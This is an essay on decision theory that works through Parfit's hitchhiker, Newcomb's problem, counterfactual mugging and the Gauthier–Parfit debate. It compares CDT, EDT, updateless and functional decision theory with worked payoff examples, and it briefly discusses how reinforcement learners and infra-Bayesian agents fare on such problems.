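Bell and colleagues expect similar effects with self-driving cars. A trial might have a car choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the trial might favour careful driving. Once many cars are always careful and people know it, drivers may start cutting in front of them. The trial measures the conditional gain but not the policy's effect on how other people drive.

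A ratifiable policy can be the best one. In the problem Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to whichever city it predicts he will choose. If escape is worth 10, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the best policy, worth 5. But a program that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge to this policy or any other.

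Programs that let their probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates do better. In a version where Death sometimes spares people in Aleppo, Bell and colleagues found that such programs reliably reached the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three actions in which these programs almost surely never converge. The only ratifiable policy in that problem chooses each action with equal probability, and a program that gets close to this policy learns to move away from it.

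The problem comes from learning the values of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that instead assign values directly to policies. These learners typically converge to the best policy among those they consider.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent that compares policies in this way. An infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it ranks each policy by its expected reward under the hypothesis least favourable to that policy. In the Newcomb test, the visible box held $1, the opaque box held $10 or nothing, and the predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5 to 1. The slope of V is then 20α − 11, so taking only the opaque box is better if α exceeds 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent chose the best policy both above and below that threshold.

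This is weak evidence about learning, because the experimenters gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn. It succeeded by calculating V for a range of policies and choosing the policy with the highest value. The test also did not cover the conflict that arises when both boxes are transparent.

The infra-Bayesian update rule is designed for that conflict. After an observation, the agent records the expected reward from the possibilities it has just ruled out and adds it to the value of each policy. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that had seen heads would still count the prize offered after tails. To do this, the agent must know what it would do under its policy after observations it did not make.

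Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, take another approach, in which a learning agent predicts its own actions as well as everything else. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with a copy of itself where a conventional learner would not. They prove that if the true state of affairs is among an agent's hypotheses, its behaviour approaches a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how far others resemble it. But these agents reason like followers of EDT, using everything they have observed so far, and a follower of EDT who is already in town does not pay.

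## Does the loss show that the agent chose irrationally?

Everyone in this dispute can agree about the traveller's figures. In advance, paying is worth 891 and refusing is worth 100, but in town refusing is better by 10. It takes three premises to get from these figures to the verdict that a traveller who keeps his money has chosen irrationally:

1. The right measure of a policy is its expected utility before the observation.
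2. That measure should include the policy's effect on how likely each observation is.
3. If a policy is best by that measure, it is rational to act on it after the observation too.

Philosophers have challenged all three. Someone who rejects any one of them can accept the arithmetic and still hold that the traveller did nothing wrong.

### Judging acts and judging policies

The best policy to adopt in advance doesn't necessarily settle what the agent should do once in town. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that we can evaluate acts, characters, rules and ways of reaching decisions, and that the best of each kind need not go together. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but a player who relies on that standard alone will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. In his view,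 CDT and EDT are standards for acts. A theory about which way of deciding would serve an agent best over her lifetime has a different subject, so he argues that its followers' better results don't count against CDT or EDT.

MacAskill suggests applying one standard, such as CDT, to everything. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. MacAskill says that betrayal is the right act, but that it may be better to be the sort of person who stays silent, for example if other people can tell what sort of person one is. Similarly, he says that the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker should have become someone who pays, but should keep the money once he reaches town. MacAskill sees no contradiction, because an act and a character are different things.

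MacAskill also doubts that earlier beliefs are a good basis for judging a choice. Suppose a diner once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice by her old beliefs, yet she should obviously order hummus. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless decision theory, replied in a comment on MacAskill's post. Ordering whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer is itself a policy, and it is the best one by her old beliefs, so judging policies in advance does not mean ignoring what one learns. If she thought avocado had a 60 per cent chance of being her favourite, she would expect to get her favourite 60 per cent of the time by always ordering avocado, and every time by following this policy.

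Demski also replies that nobody should state a decision problem without specifying how agents get into it. If the traveller is in town because a driver predicted what he would do, the problem includes the driver and the travellers she left behind. A fair test puts each kind of agent through the whole problem, including the driver's prediction, and compares their average results.

This requirement rules out some problems, such as the one about the parasite that makes people both ill and fond of cats. Someone who knows she follows CDT will pet the kitten whether or not she is infected, so her petting it is not evidence of infection. The statistics that define the problem do not apply to her, and we could put her in it only by giving her false beliefs about herself. The requirement does not rule out the transparent-box problem, because any agent can face it, and one who would take both boxes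 will usually find the large one empty.

Another argument appeals to the unity of the agent over time. The traveller has the same aim in the desert and in town, which is to live and keep as much of his money as he can. If he chooses the best action at each moment, he will pay in the desert to bind the choice he makes in town. An agent whose later decisions carry out her earlier purposes avoids that expense.

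MacAskill can accept most of this. He already agrees that it is better to be the kind of person who pays, and he can add that it is better to be a person whose decisions fit together. But he denies that this makes paying the right act. He can therefore accept the first premise as a claim about policies, and his objection is mainly to the third.

### Whether the reward goes to irrationality

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem ask those who take both why they aren't rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". There was no million for him to take by the time he chose, because the predictor had rewarded only people it expected to choose irrationally. Lewis says these people were "pre-rewarded" because their choice does not cause the reward. If he is right, the reweighting effect measures only how the world treats different kinds of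 people, and an agent should ignore it when deciding what to do.

One reply is that the predictor rewards a choice regardless of the reasoning behind it. When both boxes are transparent, she fills the large one for anyone who would leave the $1,000 behind, whether because of superstition, a promise to a friend or a theory of rational choice. Anyone who says she rewards irrationality has already assumed that leaving the $1,000 is irrational.

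MacAskill imagines a world in which followers of functional decision theory are burned at the stake. They would do badly there whatever they chose, so their bad outcome is no evidence about how to choose. To exclude such cases, *Functional Decision Theory* limits its claims to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. MacAskill objects that the paper never defines this class exactly. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, adds that a follower of CDT will not think Newcomb's problem fair either, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she cannot control.

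Lewis himself thought the argument ended in a standoff. He tried to show that everyone must admit that a predictor can reward irrationality, by imagining one who rewards whatever is irrational according to EDT. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, EDT favours one box if taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

- Taking one box is irrational. The predictor then rewards people who take one box, which raises the probability by nearly 1, so taking one box is rational.
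- Taking both boxes is irrational. The predictor then rewards people who take both, so taking both is rational.
- The two choices are equally good. The predictor then never leaves a million, so the probabilities differ by 0 and not by the 0.001 that a tie requires.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. A follower of EDT can therefore still think that her riches prove something, and Lewis can still disagree. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument doesn't settle the dispute.

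Lewis's proof depends on the box being opaque. Followers of EDT take both boxes if they can see inside, so a predictor can reward taking only one without contradiction, and EDT's followers end up poor too. In *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between two contestants, Chloe takes two boxes and Erica takes one. Chloe protests that Erica had more money in front of her and reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Followers of EDT who can see inside the boxes need an excuse much like Lewis's.

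Which agents do better also depends on how we measure success. Schwarz notes that people who take both boxes do better than others who have seen the same thing, but worse when we compare whole populations. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. That test leaves out the reweighting effect by design, and he says he cannot prove it is the better one.

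But it is hard to leave the effect out when evaluating a whole policy. A traveller who assumed a 0.9 chance of rescue whatever his policy would value refusing at 900, when it is worth 100. Followers of CDT also count the change in probabilities when the policy causes it, as in the entry game. The second premise is controversial only when evidence or prediction alone links the policy to the observation.

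Schwarz also describes how changing what the traveller cares about could get him rescued without a new theory of rationality. Suppose cheating the driver would cause him shame that lowers his utility by 15. Once in town, he would get 985 from keeping the money and 990 from paying, so he would pay under CDT, and the driver could foresee this. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. He admits that this agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such problems practically never arise. He also allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with functional decision theory.

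### Gauthier's harvest

The third premise was central to a long argument between Parfit and the philosopher David Gauthier. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers. The first farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Suppose that each gets 5 from harvesting alone, that receiving help is worth 4 and that giving it costs 2. If they help each other, each gets 7. But the first farmer gets 9 if he receives help and does not return it, and he is about to retire to Florida, where people will not know his reputation.

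The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return, and he is a good judge of sincerity. Gauthier argues as follows:

1. The farmer can sincerely promise help only if he believes that he will have sufficient reason to give it.
2. If reasons for acting depend only on an act's consequences from then on, he will have no such reason once his own crops are in.
3. He knows this now, so he cannot sincerely promise help, and he gets 5.
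4. He would do better if he counted it as a sufficient reason for an act that it belongs to the best course of action he could have chosen as a whole.

He cannot choose the course worth 9. He could promise sincerely and later change his mind, but he cannot choose both together, because a sincere promise includes the intention to keep it. The best course he can choose is to promise and then help, which is worth 7.

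Gauthier considers an objector who says that this reason is strong when the farmer makes the promise but weak when he has to keep it. Gauthier replies that the farmer can foresee this change, which would undermine his sincerity when he promises. The objector then suggests that the farmer should make himself believe, falsely, that keeping the promise is rational. Gauthier thinks this self-deception is unnecessary, because the objector has already granted that one way of deliberating serves the farmer's aim best and so has no grounds for calling it irrational. A useful belief can be false because truth does not depend on usefulness, but Gauthier thinks acts have no comparable standard apart from good deliberation. He calls a way of deliberating rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as the promise.

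### Parfit's robber and his coconut

Parfit agrees that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that acting on it is therefore rational. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is dangerous too, because the robber may kill the witnesses. The man swallows a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*, because taking the drug was rational but what the man does under its influence is not.

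Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful, because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. When the man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view this act would still be rational, because it results from an advantageous disposition.

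This is a good objection to the principle that every act resulting from a useful state of mind is rational. It is less damaging to the third premise, which covers only acts that the best policy prescribes. Burning the manuscripts is a side effect of the drug, and the robber would have fled even without the burning. In the traveller's case, however, the driver is predicting whether the traveller will pay.

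Parfit's other example does involve an act that the policy prescribes. Two people who cannot deceive each other share a desert island. One has a bomb, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave makes himself into someone who always ignores threats, and since the bomber can see this, threatening him becomes pointless. One day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If freedom is worth 10, slavery 1 and death 0, and the chance of such a lapse is 1 per cent, then always ignoring threats had an expected value of 9.9 in advance and giving in was worth 1, but once this threat is made, ignoring it means certain death.

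Parfit follows Gauthier's position through three versions, each with a different condition for when it is rational to act on a disposition. They have different consequences for the coconut and for the traveller:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent | Threatened over the coconut | Traveller in town |
|---|---|---|
| acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make his life go better | Refuses and dies | Pays |
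| still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better | Hands it over | Pays |
| has reason to believe that having it now makes his life go better | Hands it over | Keeps his money |

Gauthier at first accepted that the man should refuse and die, and later moved to the condition in the second row. Parfit then adds that the disposition once saved the man's life, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so under the second condition he should again die over a coconut, minutes before he would be free. The third condition avoids this, but it no longer supports keeping promises, because being trustworthy helps people while they are making an agreement and often just leaves them worse off when the time comes to keep it.

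In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier uses a narrower test. An agent should keep an assurance only if she expects that keeping it will leave her better off than if she had given no assurance at all. Someone who has foolishly promised to meet a friend when she needs to prepare for an important interview may break the promise. Someone who offered $100 for an object she could have had for $50 must still pay, as long as it is worth $100 to her. The traveller should pay, since he is far better off than he would be in the desert. By the same test, however, the agent should refuse after heads in counterfactual mugging, because paying leaves her $100 worse off than if she had never been willing to pay. Parfit's revised story is still a problem for the test, because a commitment that once saved a man's life has left him better off than no commitment would have, so the test favours keeping it even if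 doing so will now kill him.

Parfit also argues that the benefits of a belief do not show that it is true. Suppose a demon rewards people for believing that rational agents must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. The belief would be worth having, but it would still be false. He credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a related objection. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's rival theory is false. If the self-interest theory is false, it does not matter that, by its standard, people should believe Gauthier's. Gauthier's later argument avoids Kagan's objection because it does not start from the self-interest theory, but it still relies on the claim that nothing beyond good deliberation makes an act rational, which Parfit denies.

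### Knowingly taking less

MacAskill's main objection to the third premise rests on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*: an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most utility. The traveller breaks this rule when he pays, and so does anyone who leaves behind $1,000 they can see.

In MacAskill's example *Bomb*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take Right. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. No one else is left alive, so the agent's choice can't affect her reputation. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left.

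Suppose that death is as bad for her as losing $10 billion. If her policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb there, she dies once in 10²⁴ cases, at an average cost of a hundredth of a trillionth of a dollar. If her policy is to take Right when she sees the bomb, she almost always sees it and pays $100. Judged in advance, taking Left is clearly better. Demski accepts the recommendation to take Left because it is the best one under the probabilities that define the problem.

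These figures depend on extreme confidence that the story is true. Suppose there is a small probability p that someone planted a bomb whatever the agent would do. A policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of about $10 billion × p, which is more than $100 if p is above one in 100 million. Few people could be certain enough of what a dead stranger did to put p below that. For anyone else, taking Right is the best policy in advance as well as the best act. Some of the horror at taking Left may come from this doubt, which we have to set aside to accept MacAskill's description.

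One of MacAskill's readers pointed out that the description also omits what the agent sees in the predictor's simulation. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, she takes it, as anyone would. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made the one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. Her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so even an updateless agent takes Right.

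If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent cannot be sure whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about herself, the person now looking at the boxes. If she is simulated, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left kills her, so she takes Right. The reader observes that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". Another reader replies that even this agent would have wanted to commit to Left before opening her eyes.

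Schwarz gives a more ordinary case. Someone is being blackmailed and can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1. Functional decision theory says to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." But he adds that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Part of the disagreement may be verbal. Both sides can agree on V(π), on which disposition to give a child, and that a refuser in town is 10 better off than a payer. Parfit even allows that acts flowing from a good disposition "should be performed", in the sense that things should be such that they happen. If one side uses "rational" only for acts and the other uses it for policies, they need not disagree about anything else. A real disagreement remains if the traveller stands at the cash machine and asks for advice, because an adviser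 has to tell him either to pay or to walk away.

### Theories on which the traveller pays

Several theories tell him to pay. They differ in what they take to make the act rational:

| Theory | An act is rational if | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximisation (Gauthier) | it keeps a mutually beneficial agreement or, where there is none, serves the agent best | Refuses |
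| Resolute choice (McClennen) | it belongs to the plan that the agent adopted | Pays if she had resolved to |
| Cohesive decision theory (Meacham) | it belongs to the plan she would have done best to bind herself to at the start | Pays |
| Updateless decision theory (Wei Dai) | the best policy by her prior beliefs prescribes it | Pays |
| Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky, Soares, Levinstein) | it is the best output for her decision procedure to give | Pays |

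Gauthier's rule is about agreements. It covers the farmers, and the traveller if we treat the ride as an exchange, but it doesn't cover Omega and the agent, because they have made no agreement.

Edward McClennen set out *resolute choice* in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute agent treats having adopted a plan as a reason to carry it out, even if she would now choose differently starting afresh. McClennen contrasts her with a *sophisticated* agent, who predicts what she will want later and considers only plans she expects to follow. A sophisticated traveller would look for someone to hold his money, whereas a resolute one would resolve to pay and then do so. But resolute choice applies only to people who made a plan, so a traveller who fell asleep by the road without making one has no such reason to pay.

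Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory removes this limitation. The agent follows the plan she would have most wanted to bind herself to, given her initial beliefs, even if she did not think of it beforehand. The theory can use either the causal or the evidential sense of "if".

Updateless decision theory reaches similar results. Wei Dai's original version uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so an agent's policy can count as evidence of things the policy does not cause. Functional decision theory is stricter, because it counts only what an act causes and what else depends on the output of the agent's decision function.

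The theories disagree when the driver uses a genetic test to predict whether the traveller will pay. An updateless agent who regards his policy as evidence of his genes pays. A cohesive agent who uses the causal sense and starts from his beliefs after birth refuses. Functional decision theory also appears to recommend refusing, because a genetic test neither runs nor represents the traveller's decision procedure. MacAskill argues that most realistic predictors are like this, such as someone who predicts people's choices from whether they are Scottish or English. He concludes that functional decision theory would usually recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although the intuition that one should take one box was the main motivation for the theory. Demski suggested accepting this result.

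It can also be unclear whether two things implement the same function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same function if people there read the sign as "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill sees no further fact that could settle whether the functions are the same. If no such fact exists for the predictor and the agent either, functional decision theory does not determine what the agent should do.

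Schwarz raises a related problem. Evaluating an alternative under the theory means supposing that a decision function gave a different output than it does. That supposition is mathematically false, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. *Functional Decision Theory* lists this as an open problem.

He also doubts that followers of functional decision theory always do better. In his case *Procreation*, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed the theory when facing the same choice. Suppose that the man's life is worth 10 without children and 4 with them, and that never existing is worth 0. If the theory recommended having no children, he would have had, say, only a 10 per cent chance of being born. By the theory's standard, having no children is therefore worth 1 (10 per cent of 10) and having them is worth 4, so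 he has them. A follower of CDT in his position has no children and a life worth 10. The father's choice depends on what the theory recommends, not on the son's disposition, so the man gives up 6 units of value only to raise the probability of his existence in the theory's calculation.

### In advance of what?

The first premise refers to a time before the observation, but people usually learn things in several steps. Consider a game with Omega and No-mega, the predictor who rewards people for being unwilling to pay Omega. The agent first sees a card, which is equally likely to be red or black:

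- If the card is black, No-mega gives her $400 if she would refuse to pay Omega.
- If the card is red, Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks her for $100. After tails, Omega gives her $300 if she would have paid after heads.

She sees a red card and then heads. Should she pay?

| When she judges the policies | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the card | $50 | $200 | Refuse |
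| After the red card, before the coin | $100 | $0 | Pay |
| After the coin | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

Before the card is drawn, paying is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100) = $50, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 400 = $200. After a red card, No-mega is ruled out and paying is better by $100. A resolute agent who plans then will pay, while one who planned before the draw will refuse. Evaluating the choice from an earlier point can therefore make paying look worse as well as better.

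If the observation includes everything the agent learned before acting, she should judge her policy from before she learned the rules of the game, not just from before she saw the card. Her decision would then depend on how likely she found No-mega, compared with Omega, before she had heard of either. If p is the probability of meeting No-mega, paying is worth 100(1 − p) and refusing is worth 400p, so she should pay only if p is below 0.2.

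That earlier self may have been badly misinformed. Suppose the colour of the card stands for a fact about the world, and the agent has since found conclusive evidence that No-mega never existed. If her prior gave No-mega a probability of 0.5, she will still refuse to pay Omega, and she will refuse to commit to paying even if she is offered the chance just before the toss. She gives up an expected $100 for a reward that she knows nobody will pay.

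The choice of prior is even harder when the uncertainty is mathematical. Omega might replace the coin with a distant digit of π, asking for $100 if it is odd and giving the prize if it is even. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit may regard the two as equally likely, so being willing to pay has an expected value of $100. If the digit is odd, an agent whose prior includes all of mathematics knows this and sees nothing to gain from being willing to pay. Defenders of updateless decision theory don't agree on how much mathematics a prior should contain. The question doesn't arise for CDT and EDT, because their advice depends only on what the agent believes now.

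### How much to defer to an earlier self

UDT1.01, the version of updateless decision theory for which Diffractor proposed local affineness, compromises between the agent's earlier and present beliefs. It separates an act's effects on the future, on how likely the agent was to reach her present situation, and on situations that did not arise. For each effect, the agent uses the beliefs of her most recent self who could still have committed to the act and did not yet know the outcome that effect concerns.

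For effects on the future, the relevant self is her present one. For the chance of rescue, it is the traveller in the desert just before the driver looked at him. For Omega's prize, it is the agent just before the coin landed. Later selves would regard the matter as already settled. Earlier selves would have preferred to wait, because they could make the same commitment later with better information. Selves in situations that did not arise cannot bind her, and she may be unable to work out what they would believe.

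In the game with the card, UDT1.01 gives the same verdict as judging everything beforehand, which is to refuse. Paying costs $100 with probability 0.25, gains $300 with probability 0.25 and loses $400 with probability 0.5, for an expected value of −$150. The verdicts can differ if the agent learns something she had not planned for. Suppose she assumed that Omega's prize was $300, and discovers after seeing the card that it is $3,000. An agent bound by her original plan would still refuse. Under UDT1.01, she uses the later figure for the prize and the earlier probability for the black card, so paying is worth −$25 + $750 − $200 = $525 more than refusing.

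Under this scheme, her earlier beliefs do not bind her absolutely, because the harm of keeping a commitment can outweigh its benefits if that harm turns out to be far larger than her earlier self imagined. The scheme also includes a correction for cases in which waiting is a mistake, such as when a business rival reads signed contracts but cannot foresee later decisions. The proof that no other way of deciding improves on the scheme rests on strong assumptions, including some about how well the agent's later estimates agree with her earlier ones.

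A related proposal, *open-minded updatelessness*, lets the agent revise her prior when she becomes aware of possibilities she had never considered, but not in response to ordinary observations, such as the result of a coin flip. This helps with the agent who had never heard of No-mega, but it requires distinguishing between discovering a possibility and learning that it is true, and both can easily happen in a single conversation.

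Another approach is to ask what the agent cares about. Someone who has seen heads may care only about the world she lives in, and not about a prize in a world where the coin landed tails. Her uncertainty about the coin can then be treated as partly uncertainty about which world matters to her. If all her uncertainty is of this kind, she should update on everything she learns, and if none of it is, she should update on nothing. Most people would probably place themselves somewhere in between. On this approach, an agent can refuse Omega without making a mistake.

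The traveller has a more personal reason to pay than the agent who has seen heads. Suppose, as before, that the driver reads him correctly with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin. If he arrives in town willing to pay, the probability is 8/9 that his willingness got him there and 1/9 that the coin toss did. The agent who has seen heads knows for certain that her willingness to pay Omega has gained her nothing. Someone can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega if she thinks that having benefited from a policy is a reason to keep following it when it costs her money, but that a benefit no one received is not.
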